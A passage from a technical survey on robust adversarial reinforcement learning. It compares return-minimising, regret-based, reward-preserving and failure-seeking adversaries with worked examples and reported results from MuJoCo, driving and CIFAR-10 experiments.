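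Now suppose the adversary alone pays a quadratic cost with weight 0.5, that is, ½ × 0.5 × ψ². Its step becomes

ψ′ = 0.95ψ − 0.1θ

The squared distance now shrinks by about 4% per step on average, and after 100 steps the distance is roughly an eighth of what it was.

The adversary's cost helps the players converge because it gives the adversary's payoff a peak in ψ. Because the cost depends only on the adversary's own choice, the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum game. In the zero-sum game f = θψ + ¼ψ², both players take exactly the same steps as they do with the cost, and converge at the same rate. Other departures from exactly opposed rewards can make convergence worse. If the adversary's reward is −2θψ, for example, it is no longer exactly opposed to the agent's, and simultaneous steps spiral outwards faster, by a factor of √1.02 each time.

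A better optimiser also converges on the original game. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the starting point. Each step then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9901. The optimiser therefore causes the cycling, and the players' rewards can remain opposed.

Training runs show swings in return that are consistent with cycling. Zhang and colleagues tested one Hopper agent at five points in its training, and its return without an attack fell from 3,440 to 1,161, then rose to 3,013. On Walker2d, the return under a fixed type of attack rose to 1,744, fell to 739 and ended at 3,239. They report that training converged reliably in all their environments, and robustness rose overall. The swings are only weak evidence of cycling because ordinary PPO runs are also noisy.

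### An adversary too strong for a beginner

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) that robust adversarial training can also be unstable in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest settings in control theory. In this setting, the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and all costs are quadratic. The adversary in that work applies forces rather than altering observations.

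A one-dimensional example shows one way training can fail. The state s is the distance from a target. The agent applies a force a = −ks and the adversary adds a force w, so the next state is s′ = s + a + w. At each step the agent's reward is −s² − a² + 5w², and the adversary's reward is the negative of this. Without an adversary, any k between 0 and 2 brings the state to zero.

Suppose the agent starts training at k = 0.4. The adversary can push back with w = 0.4s, which cancels the agent's action and leaves the state where it is. The agent then pays

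s² + 0.16s² − 0.8s² = 0.36s²

on every step forever, so its total cost is infinite. At k = 0.6 the same trick would lose the adversary 0.44s² per step. This game has an equilibrium, with k at about 0.72, but an agent that meets a fully trained adversary at k = 0.4 has no finite cost to improve on.

Unlike in the bilinear game, smaller or cleverer gradient steps don't remove this problem, because it lies in the agent's starting policy.

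False readings change which starting policies are dangerous. If the adversary adds w to the reading instead of applying it as a force, the agent pushes with a = −k(s + w). At k = 0.4, the adversary can freeze the state only by reporting zero, which incurs a penalty of 5s² for a gain of s². At k = 1.2, which is safe against forces, it can report 5s/3. The agent then pushes by −2s, so the state alternates between s and −s indefinitely and the agent loses about 2.8s² per step. In this example, an agent that pushes too weakly is vulnerable to forces, while one that pushes too strongly is vulnerable to false readings.

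Researchers who keep the adversary's reward opposed to the agent's usually use a curriculum that strengthens the adversary gradually. In quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), a method by Reddi and colleagues, the adversary picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(−J/α), where J is the agent's expected return after that action. The adversary acts at random when α is very large and picks the most damaging action as α approaches 0. The algorithm lowers α in small steps, and only while the agent's return stays above a set threshold.

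Reddi and colleagues tested the frozen agents on 15 tasks, once against a newly trained adversary and once without an adversary but with altered properties such as mass and friction. The reported changes are relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

| Training method | Performance against a fresh adversary | Robustness to altered physics |
|---|---|---|
| Robust adversarial training, full strength throughout | −5.7% | +10.1% |
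| Hand-made curriculum on the adversary's force | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic curriculum on the adversary's force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reran these methods in 2026 on four tasks with five seeds each, and did not clearly reproduce the gain against a fresh adversary. QARL averaged 254 against 258 for full-strength training on Walker-Run, 145 against 153 on Hopper-Stand, and 293 against 268 on Cheetah-Run. The two tied on Cartpole-Balance. The spread between seeds was larger than any of these differences.

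The same paper changes the adversary's reward to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) grows as the robot nears failure, for instance when its torso drops too low. The adversary therefore loses reward if it keeps the agent in near-failure states, where there is little left to learn. Both players influence R(s), so this game is truly general-sum. This method averaged 300 on Walker-Run and 310 on Cheetah-Run. It also builds on QARL and changes how the value networks learn, so the new reward accounts for only part of the improvement.

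These curricula all concern forces, but Nakanishi and colleagues saw a similar problem with false readings. On Ant, the soft version of VALT broke down if every stored step came from an attacked run, while an equal mix of attacked and clean runs generally worked well. The adversary's reward stayed opposed to the agent's throughout, so the main cause of collapse is exposing a weak agent to the full perturbation budget too soon, and changing the adversary's reward is one of several remedies.

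### Learning to beat one opponent

An agent can also overfit to the adversary it trains against. Zhang and colleagues trained agents against an older gradient-based attack by Pattanaik and colleagues (2018). On HalfCheetah, the agent's average return was 5,440 under that attack but 447 under a learned adversary. On Hopper, it was 2,681 and 291, and the lower figure is less than half of what an ordinary PPO agent keeps under attack. The agents failed because they trained on too narrow a range of attacks, not because of the adversary's objective, since both attacks aim to lower the agent's return.

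Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, address this with a growing pool of opponents. Their method, GRAD, adapts policy space response oracles, an algorithm that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. Play every agent in the pool against every adversary and enter the average returns in a payoff table.
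2. Compute the equilibrium mixture for each side of that table.
3. Train a new agent against the adversaries' mixture and a new adversary against the agents' mixture.
4. Add both to the pool.

Drawing from a pool of policies also prevents cycling. In the bilinear game with θ and ψ limited to the range from −1 to 1, players that always switch to their best response cycle through the four corners forever. An agent that draws θ = −1 or θ = 1 with equal probability is already playing an equilibrium strategy. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium for tasks with finitely many steps and actions. The underlying algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case, and they acknowledge that the amount of computation may be a limitation.

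They also restrict the adversary. Real sensor errors tend to drift, whereas the usual set B(s) lets an error jump from +ε to −ε between two steps. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, a temporally coupled adversary must satisfy

|pₜ| ≤ ε and |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ| ≤ ε̄

with ε̄ usually set to ε/5. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return over five MuJoCo tasks was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest earlier method. The comparison included an alternating method retrained with a coupled adversary, so the gain doesn't come only from having seen this type of attack.

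Every coupled attack is also available to an uncoupled adversary, so a perfect uncoupled adversary would do at least as much damage as a coupled one. But when Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-PPO, a defence that estimates worst-case values without training an adversary, the attack was effective at a coupling limit of ε̄ = 0.02 and weakened as they relaxed the limit. The less restricted adversaries had failed to find stronger attacks that were available to them. An agent that trains against such an adversary prepares for the attacks the optimiser found, which may be far from the worst case.

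### Excessive caution

Agents trained for worst-case observations often do badly when their observations are unaltered. On HalfCheetah, the smoothness penalty cut the clean return from 7,117 to 3,632. This drop comes from training the agent to act similarly on all observations in B(s). An adversary's opposed reward cannot be the cause, because no adversary took part in that training.

The most recent zero-sum method separates caution during learning from caution during use. Venkatesh and colleagues assume a Stackelberg order with opposed interests. They start from belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024. The agent keeps a set M of all the true states that fit its readings and actions so far, and on reading s̃ it picks

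argmax over a of min over m in M ∩ B(s̃) of Q(m, a)

The algorithm uses the same worst-case reasoning to choose actions and to estimate the value of the next state during learning. To find out which use matters, Venkatesh and colleagues built a variant called pessimistic-behavior, greedy-target (PB-GT) Q-learning. It collects data under attack with the cautious rule but learns ordinary values, and after training it takes the action with the highest value for the observation it receives. They then tested each set of learned values with both the cautious rule and this greedy one.

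The main test is a five-by-five grid with a reward of 10 for reaching gold, −10 for hitting a bomb and −1 for every other step. The adversary can report any neighbouring cell, and a run stops after 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over 500 seeds, and the last column averages each seed's worst result across 21 learned attackers and no attack.

| Learned values | Rule in use | No attack | Worst of 22 conditions |
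|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | cautious | −687 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −976 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | cautious | −732 | −848 |

Most of the protection comes from using the cautious rule to choose actions. With pessimistic values, it beat the greedy rule in the worst condition on 90 per cent of seeds. PB-GT with its own greedy rule did little better than ordinary Q-learning, so training on attacked data achieved almost nothing by itself. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 500, an ordinary network that had never trained under attack scored the full 500 under both random noise and a random-search attack when it used the cautious rule, but averaged 291 and 300 respectively with the greedy rule. These results come from value-based agents on small tasks, so they may not carry over to PPO policies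 on walking robots. The cautious rule also requires more computation, and each CartPole decision took about 34 times as long.

On the grid, the pessimistic agent's caution nearly cancels the benefit. About 70 per cent of its runs without an attack hit the 1,000-step limit, and on 268 of the 500 seeds its worst result came without an attack. Even with true readings, an average of 3.6 cells remained possible, and near the bomb this uncertainty made the agent avoid the path to the gold.

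Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this result to the budget, since an error of one cell is large on such a small map, though they did not test a larger map. Results on their other tasks support this explanation. On a continuous version of the grid, where the relative error was smaller, the cautious agent's clean return was 3.7, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent. On CartPole, the cautious agent's clean return was no lower than the ordinary agent's.

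The opposed reward is partly responsible for this problem, although it did not cause cycling or overfitting. Taking the minimum over all possible states makes sense if an adversary will exploit every opportunity. If the adversary is penalised for each altered reading, as in the driving example, or is usually absent, the agent gives up return to guard against attacks that will rarely happen. Shrinking B(s) reduces that loss, but the guarantee then covers only smaller errors.

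## Training against an adversary that must leave the task solvable

A reinforcement learning agent learns by comparing better outcomes with worse ones. If an adversary can hold the return at its minimum whatever the agent does, every action looks equally bad and learning stops.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one network to build mazes and another to find the goal in them. The builder produced mazes with unreachable goals when its reward was the negative of the agent's return. Agents trained this way later solved 10 per cent of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth and none in a hand-designed maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly reports that agents trained against return-minimising adversaries did badly even on ordinary levels. The paper suggests that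 the adversary found levels where the agent never received reward and so had nothing to learn from.

Both experiments altered the environment, but an adversary that alters observations can do comparable damage if B(s) is large enough to let it hide what the agent needs to see, for example by blanking a camera image. One remedy is to reward the adversary for keeping a good return achievable for the agent.

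### Weighing harm against solvability

The weighted objective in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, α × (−V₁) + (1 − α) × V*(ν), rewards the adversary both for the agent's loss and for the best attainable return V*(ν). Suppose a driving agent faces three possible changes to its camera image:

| Change to the image | Agent's return | Best attainable return | Adversary's reward, α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
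|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 9 | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Shifted lane markings | 2 | 8 | −2 | 3 | 8 |
| Blank image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1 the adversary only minimises the agent's return, so it blanks the image. The agent's best commitment is then its maximin policy. At α = 0.5 the adversary's payoff is half the agent's regret, so it shifts the lane markings, which lowers the current agent's return but leaves it able to learn to do better. At α = 0 the adversary ignores the current agent's return and picks the easiest conditions. With these numbers, the adversary shifts the markings for any α between about 0.22 and 0.8.

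The balance changes as the agent improves. Once the agent earns the best attainable return under every observation change, V₁ equals V* and the adversary's reward becomes (1 − 2α)V*. With α above 0.5, the adversary maximises its reward by minimising the attainable return, so it goes back to the blank image. With α below 0.5, it moves towards easy conditions. Setting α slightly too high is therefore riskier than setting it slightly too low.

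The agent can keep maximising its ordinary return. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains a driving planner and compares it with a fixed reference planner under the same attack. The reference planner's return doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so minimising regret and maximising return give the same expected gradient. Subtracting the two returns can still reduce noise. If both planners' returns have a variance of 100 across traffic scenes and a covariance of 80, the variance of the regret is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40. Subtraction can instead add noise when the second agent is also learning. In experiments by Dennis and colleagues, agents trained on ordinary reward solved more complex mazes than agents trained on regret, probably because the other agent's results varied so much.

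### An oracle and an agent that looks ahead

Nobody knows V*(ν) in a large task, so the Stackelberg method, called RRL-Stack, trains a second agent to estimate it. This oracle agent faces the same adversary as the main agent. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The agent and the oracle each run in the simulator against the current adversary.
2. The agent updates its weights, taking the adversary's likely reply into account.
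3. The adversary moves its weights in the direction αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, where g₁ lowers the agent's return fastest and g₂ raises the oracle's return fastest.
4. The oracle trains against the updated adversary until it stops improving.

The program can also set α automatically. It searches for the value that makes αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ as short as possible, which stops the longer gradient from dominating, and then averages that value with earlier ones.

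The second step is where the method departs from ordinary training. A policy gradient treats the adversary's weights ψ as fixed while the agent changes its own weights θ. But an agent that commits first should expect ψ to follow θ. If ψ*(θ) is the adversary's best response, the full effect of changing θ is

dV₁/dθ = ∂V₁/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) × ∂V₁/∂ψ

At a best response, the adversary's own gradient ∂V₂/∂ψ is zero, and it must remain zero as θ changes. The implicit function theorem turns this condition into a formula for how the response moves:

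dψ*/dθ = (∂²V₂/∂θ∂ψ) × (−∂²V₂/∂ψ²)⁻¹

The inverse may not exist. In the two-number game where the agent's return is θψ and the adversary's is −θψ, the second derivative in ψ is 0. RRL-Stack therefore adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, before inverting. With λ = 0.5, the response term in this game is −1/0.5 = −2, and the agent follows ψ − 2θ instead of ψ. With steps of 0.1,

θ′ = 0.8θ + 0.1ψ

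ψ′ = ψ − 0.1θ

After 100 steps, the players' distance from the equilibrium is less than a thousandth of what it was at the start. With plain simultaneous steps, it would have grown to 1.6 times the starting distance. The rewards are exactly opposed in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the agent's foresight.

Raising λ weakens that foresight, and for very large values the update becomes an ordinary policy gradient. For intermediate values, the update resembles learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), an earlier method in which a player anticipates only one gradient step by its opponent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) derives the LOLA update for the same two-number game. If the opponent's step has size η, the agent follows ψ − 2ηθ, which is the RRL-Stack update with λ = 1/(2η).

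Anticipating the adversary's response takes a lot of computation, because the matrix of second derivatives has n² entries for n weights. A small Hopper adversary that reads 11 sensors, has two hidden layers of 64 units and outputs 11 changes has 5,643 weights, so its matrix has about 32 million entries. The RRL-Stack paper leaves approximations that need less computation to later work. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a version for PPO that estimates the cross-derivative from sampled runs. In that paper, the leader designs a robot's body and the follower learns to control it, so there is no adversary.

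Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to altered observations in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. Their method penalises a team of agents for acting differently on true and perturbed observations. They argue that when the policy and the perturbation are treated as equals, a small change in the perturbation can require a large change in the policy, which makes training unstable. Accounting for the perturbation's response when optimising the policy makes the optimisation problem smoother.

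### Merging traffic and delayed engines

In RRL-Stack's first experiment, the adversary controls another vehicle, and in the second it delays the agent's actions. Neither adversary alters the agent's observations. Each result covers five policies from different random seeds, with 48 test episodes per policy.

The first task is to merge from a ramp onto a highway before the ramp ends. The adversary sets the aggressiveness of a car in the middle lane, and the car accelerates in proportion to that setting. When a return-minimising adversary updated three times for each agent update, training collapsed after about 20 iterations. The adversary learned to make the car block the lane before the agent could enter, and the agent learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. The agent's return stayed at the lowest possible value for the rest of training.

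With α = 0.5, the agent learned to enter the middle lane and then immediately move to the leftmost one, out of the other car's way. When tested at aggressiveness levels from 0 to 10, it earned much more reward than the return-minimising method's agent or one trained without an adversary, and its results varied less. But RRL-Stack differs from the return-minimising method in both the adversary's reward and the agent's optimiser, so the highway results don't show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

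In the second task, LunarLander, robustness did depend on α. The agent lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none, and the adversary delays each command by 0 to 10 steps. With the optimiser fixed, agents trained at α = 0.4 and α = 0.5 coped best with delays. Those trained at α = 0 were not robust, and those trained at 0.6 and 1 were too cautious. This fits the calculation above, in which an adversary with α over 0.5 goes back to making the task unsolvable once the agent has mastered it. Choosing α automatically worked about as well as setting it to 0.4 or 0.5.

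With the game fixed at α = 0.5, the Stackelberg gradient trained more steadily than either alternating single updates or giving the adversary three updates per turn, and its final results varied much less. The reward and the optimiser therefore both contributed to the benefit. However, every method had low returns when the delay exceeded four steps.

### Regret as a brake on the Hopper

Dennis and colleagues had already used regret in 2020, in a method called PAIRED. A second agent, the antagonist, is on the adversary's side. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several runs under the same conditions, and the adversary's reward is

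regret ≈ highest antagonist return − average protagonist return

If the task is impossible, the protagonist and antagonist both fail and the adversary gets no reward. If the agents get more reward for finishing sooner, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. This produces a curriculum without a preset schedule. PAIRED agents solved the hand-designed labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and the hand-designed maze in 18 per cent.

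Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist's policy is minimax-regret, meaning it minimizes the largest possible regret. Their proof treats the game as zero-sum in regret.

The MuJoCo comparison used a modified Hopper in which the adversary applied extra torques to the joints, so this result also concerns the dynamics. The adversary saw only the time step, not the robot's state. After 100 iterations without an adversary, the limit on its torques rose from 0.1 to 1.0 times the agent's own strength over 300 iterations. This gradual increase only postponed the agent's collapse. Once the return-minimising adversary reached full strength, it drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary had the same strength but kept the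 task feasible, and the agent trained against it coped better with changes to the robot's physical properties at test time.

### Preserving a share of the reward

An adversary can also keep a reward opposed to the agent's but have a limit on how much damage it may do. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue that this limit should depend on where the agent is. An agent can recover from badly corrupted readings in open ground, but the same corruption may make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. If there is another route, strong attacks near the bridge are useful because they teach the agent to avoid it, but if the bridge is the only route, the attacks there must be weak. Earlier restraints, such as penalising large perturbations or limiting how fast they change, don't adapt to the agent's location.

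For an action a in state s, let Q_clean be the best return without an attack, Q_worst the best return under the worst attack, and Q_ξ the best return of a policy adapted to the attack ξ. The attack preserves a share β of the reward if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + β [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and β is 0.6, the attack must leave the agent able to attain a return of at least 68. At β = 0 any permitted attack qualifies, while at β = 1 an attack must not reduce the attainable return at all. The paper calls this share α, but it works in the opposite direction from the α in RRL-Stack.

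The share also determines when the agent should be cautious. If attacks remove as much reward as they are allowed to, the agent should switch to a safer option when its gain in worst-case return exceeds β/(1 − β) times its loss in clean return. In the earlier driving example, caution lowers the clean return by 4 and raises the worst-case return by 6, so the agent should drive cautiously only if β is below 0.6. If unrestrained attacks would destroy all reward everywhere, a reward-preserving adversary merely rescales the rewards. The best policy is then the same as without attacks, and the agent learns to recover from false readings but not to choose safer routes.

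No one can compute these best returns for a neural network agent, so Schott and colleagues approximate them with a reference policy, a copy of the agent whose weights trail behind the current ones. For attacks on observations, the adversary chooses its strength η as follows:

1. One value network predicts the reference policy's return with no attack and with attacks at the maximum strength. These two figures and β set the minimum return that must remain.
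2. A second network predicts the reference policy's return if the next attack has strength η and later attacks preserve the share β.
3. The program tries 40 strengths, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest, η*, that leaves at least the minimum return.
4. It draws the actual strength from an exponential distribution that puts 99 per cent of its probability below η*.

The average draw is about 22 per cent of η*, so most attacks are much milder than the limit allows, with an occasional severe one. The adversary uses a separate gradient calculation to search for the direction of change in the readings that most lowers the estimated value of the agent's action.

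Schott and colleagues attacked only observations and used only HalfCheetah, with three training seeds per setting. They trained an SAC agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then for another 30 million under attack. Values of β from 0.3 to 0.7 gave good returns over a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one constant strength were robust mainly at that strength. Agents trained at uniformly random strengths were robust over a wider range, but got lower returns than the β = 0.6 agent both with and without attacks. In further tests with other attacks, some agents specialised for one strength did slightly better at that strength.

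This is the most direct evidence that restraint helps against false observations, but the tests used only random and one-step gradient attacks like those in training, not a learned adversary that plans ahead. Agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on an older gradient attack lost more than 90 per cent of their HalfCheetah return against a learned adversary, so the β = 0.6 agent may have a similar weakness.

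### What "solvable" means for an agent that sees false readings

When an adversary applies forces, the agent and the oracle can both observe the true state, so the oracle's return is a fair target. If the adversary alters observations instead, V* depends on what the oracle is allowed to observe and what other information it is given.

In the three-state ring, the agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in states 2 and 3. Suppose it is equally likely to start in any state and γ is 0.99. One adversary always shows "state 1". Another renames the states, showing state 1 as 2, state 2 as 3 and state 3 as 1. The best attainable return depends on who is trying to attain it:

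| Who is acting | Adversary always shows state 1 | Adversary renames the states |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that sees the true state | 100 | 100 |
| Oracle that sees false readings but has trained against this adversary | 66.7 | 100 |
| Agent that must be ready for any adversary | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Every observation attack looks solvable if regret is measured against an oracle that sees the true state. An adversary rewarded for that regret would always show "state 1" and receive 33.3, even though the agent already does as well as it can, so the requirement to leave the task solvable would not restrain the adversary.

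Giving the oracle the same false readings fixes this case. If the agent always stays, its regret is 0 against the uninformative adversary but 33.3 against one that shows true readings, because an agent that used them could earn 100. The adversary would then show true readings, which gives the agent a reason to use its sensors. But an oracle trained against one fixed adversary can also learn to undo that adversary's renaming. The agent can't do this if it doesn't know which renaming it faces, so even this oracle sets too high a target. The reference policy of Schott and colleagues receives the same perturbed readings as the agent and is only slightly behind it in training. Its performance therefore doesn't depend on information hidden from the agent, but it may also make a task look unsolvable when a better policy could solve it.

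*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how regret that no agent can remove disrupts training. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical but have the goal at opposite ends of the bar. Reaching the goal earns 1 and reaching the wrong end earns −1. An agent that cannot tell the mazes apart averages 0 at best, while an oracle that knows the maze earns 1, so the regret stays at 1. Other mazes are solvable but produce a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent hardly ever practises the mazes it could learn to solve.

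Their remedy fixes the agent's behaviour for every history that can occur in the mazes already used, trains a new adversary on the remaining mazes, and repeats. The overall worst-case regret stays the same, and the worst-case regret on the remaining mazes can only improve. This works when the agent can tell the two groups of mazes apart. An observation adversary's false readings are often ones the agent would also see in normal operation, so the agent's behaviour can still change on fewer histories.

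Unlike an adversary that applies forces, one that falsifies observations can't change the return of an agent that ignores them. The attainable return therefore can't fall below that of the best policy that ignores its observations, which is 66.7 on the ring. This floor may be very low for a robot that needs its sensors to stay upright.

### Comparing the agent with itself

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of the oracle by defining regret as a policy's value without an attack minus the same policy's value under attack. An agent that ignores its observations has zero regret by this measure, however badly it performs, so low regret is useful only if the agent also earns a good return without an attack.

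This regret is hard to minimise directly, so they replace it with a sum that needs no adversary:

D(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ × expected D(z′)

Here z is the reading, a is the agent's action and N(z) is the set of true states that could have produced the reading. Over all steps, the agent adds up the reward it would lose if the true state were the worst one in N(z). A driving agent can keep this sum low by leaving more space around other cars. The sum doesn't include the effect of a wrong action leading to worse states later.

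Two versions were tested on MuJoCo. RAD-PPO minimises the sum with PPO. RAD-CHT also trains a series of return-minimising adversaries and responds to a mixture of them. RADIAL is an earlier method that penalises sensitivity. Each cell gives the clean return, then the return under an attack with ε = 0.15 that picks the reading most able to change the agent's action.

| Training method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
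|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,741 / 970 | 5,566 / 1,483 | 3,635 / 680 |
| RADIAL | 3,737 / 2,401 | 4,724 / 4,008 | 5,251 / 3,895 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,136 / 1,510 | 3,993 / 3,530 | 4,594 / 3,928 |
| RAD-PPO | 3,473 / 2,783 | 4,426 / 4,240 | 4,743 / 3,922 |
| RAD-CHT | 3,506 / 2,910 | 4,230 / 4,180 | 4,790 / 4,228 |

RAD-CHT loses the least under attack on all three tasks. RAD-PPO loses less than the earlier methods on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but more than WocaR-PPO on Walker2d. This attack does not plan ahead, so a highway task in which a learned adversary shifts the apparent positions of nearby cars is a stronger test. On that task, three versions of the regret method scored between 20.6 and 22.7, while ordinary PPO scored 13.6 and WocaR 6.2. Including regret in the agent's objective can thus help against false observations. The adversaries still minimised the agent's return, so these results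 don't support giving an adversary a regret reward.

### Does restraint give up the guarantee?

A maximin policy guarantees its return against every adversary within B(s). A minimax-regret policy guarantees something else. If its largest regret is ρ, then for every permitted adversary

V₁(π, ν) ≥ V*(ν) − ρ

This guarantee is weak when the adversary keeps the best attainable return low. In the choice between driving fast and driving cautiously, the minimax-regret agent always comes within 2.4 of the best attainable return, but it earns only 3.6 when misled, compared with the maximin agent's 6. The objection to restraining the adversary is therefore correct in theory.

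Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two environments. The first policy earns 0 in both environments, while the second earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. A maximin designer picks the first policy, giving up a possible 100 to avoid losing 1. The largest regret is 100 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so a designer who minimises the largest regret picks the second.

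Those who favour restraining the adversary can reply that the guarantee holds only for the exact maximin policy, which training may not produce. The highway agent trained against a return-minimising adversary drove into the end of the ramp, so the guarantee did not protect it.

That reply holds only where training collapses. The adversaries in the highway and Hopper collapses were strong enough to make the task impossible. Zhang and colleagues found that alternating training converged reliably when the observation perturbations were small. Pinto and colleagues also trained successfully against a return-minimising adversary that applied forces. When training against a return-minimising adversary is stable, replacing that adversary with a gentler one gives up worst-case protection without solving a problem.

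If training collapses, the designer can also shrink B(s). A maximin policy for the smaller set still has a guarantee against every adversary restricted to that set, and the designer can state exactly which errors the guarantee covers. Restraining the adversary through its reward does not establish which errors are covered, because a real attacker can still use the perturbations that the adversary avoided during training.

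A designer who prefers the restrained adversary can seek a guarantee from upper bounds on the gap between a policy's clean and worst-case returns. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* derives new bounds of this kind and adjusts the weight of its smoothness penalty during training to keep the gap small. These bounds depend on the finished policy and on B(s), not on the adversary used in training. They are useful only if they are tight, and the original bound by Zhang and colleagues was loose.

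## Training against an adversary rewarded for causing failures

The reward that trains a walking robot is usually a sum of many terms, such as those for matching a commanded speed, moving smoothly and keeping the joints within their limits. An adversary that minimises this sum may do best by making the robot move less smoothly, even if the designer mainly cares whether the robot falls. Some researchers therefore reward the adversary directly for causing failures.

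Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a fall ends the run. An adversary can either make the robot's joints jitter, which cuts its reward to −0.2 per step but leaves it upright, or trip the robot at once.

| Attack | Agent's return | Adversary's return, opposed reward | Adversary's return, 1 for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Jitter | −20 | 20 | 0 |
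| Trip | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The adversary with the opposed reward chooses jitter, because a fall would spare the robot any further penalties. The agent then never practises recovering from a trip. If jitter left the robot with 0.3 per step, its return would be 30, and the adversary would trip it instead. Minimising reward and causing failures can therefore require different attacks when penalties can outweigh the reward for staying up. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the two aims largely overlap.

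The designer could also fix this example by subtracting 50 from the agent's reward whenever it falls. Tripping would then be the most damaging attack, and the rewards would still be exactly opposed. But a large penalty can teach the agent to avoid falls by barely moving.

### The argument from image classification

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that opposed rewards produce weak adversaries. It concerns image classifiers, which an attacker tries to fool with small changes to a picture. The designer wants a low error rate, but each answer is either right or wrong, so the error rate's gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Designers therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class.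 In standard adversarial training, the classifier minimises this loss and the attacker maximises it.

The following case uses an example from the paper with ten classes. The attacker can produce either of two pictures:

| Picture | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Loss | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.18 | −0.01 | right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.02 | wrong |

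An attacker that maximises the loss picks A, which leaves the classifier's prediction correct but with very low confidence, instead of B, which would have made the prediction wrong.

The substitute loss works for the classifier because it is an upper bound on the error. Any wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so a low average loss guarantees a low error rate. The attacker has no such guarantee, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself. Robey and colleagues conclude that the classifier should keep minimising the loss, while the attacker should instead maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. They prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted changes is positive, the corresponding change causes a misclassification, and otherwise no permitted change can.

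Their attack, BETA, searches once for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, altering each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The table compares training against BETA with training against PGD, the usual attack on the loss. Both attacks took ten gradient steps during training. Each cell gives accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the end of training.

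| Training attack | No attack | Under PGD | Under BETA | Under APGD, a stronger attack on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7 / 83.2 | 46.7 / 39.9 | 43.6 / 40.2 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| BETA | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.7 / 45.4 | 44.5 / 44.4 | 44.3 / 44.1 |

At the best checkpoint, the two methods are about equally robust. They differ later, when the PGD-trained classifier suffers from robust overfitting, a loss of accuracy on attacked test images as training continues. Changing the attacker's objective therefore made training more reliable.

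If the largest loss over all permitted changes to a picture is below 1, no permitted change can fool the classifier on that picture. Robey and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say the usual method voids all guarantees of robustness. But accuracy under attack is about 45 per cent, so more than half of the test pictures don't meet this condition, and for those pictures the loss doesn't show which changes would fool the classifier. The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum, which gradient search may miss.

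### How far the argument carries over to control

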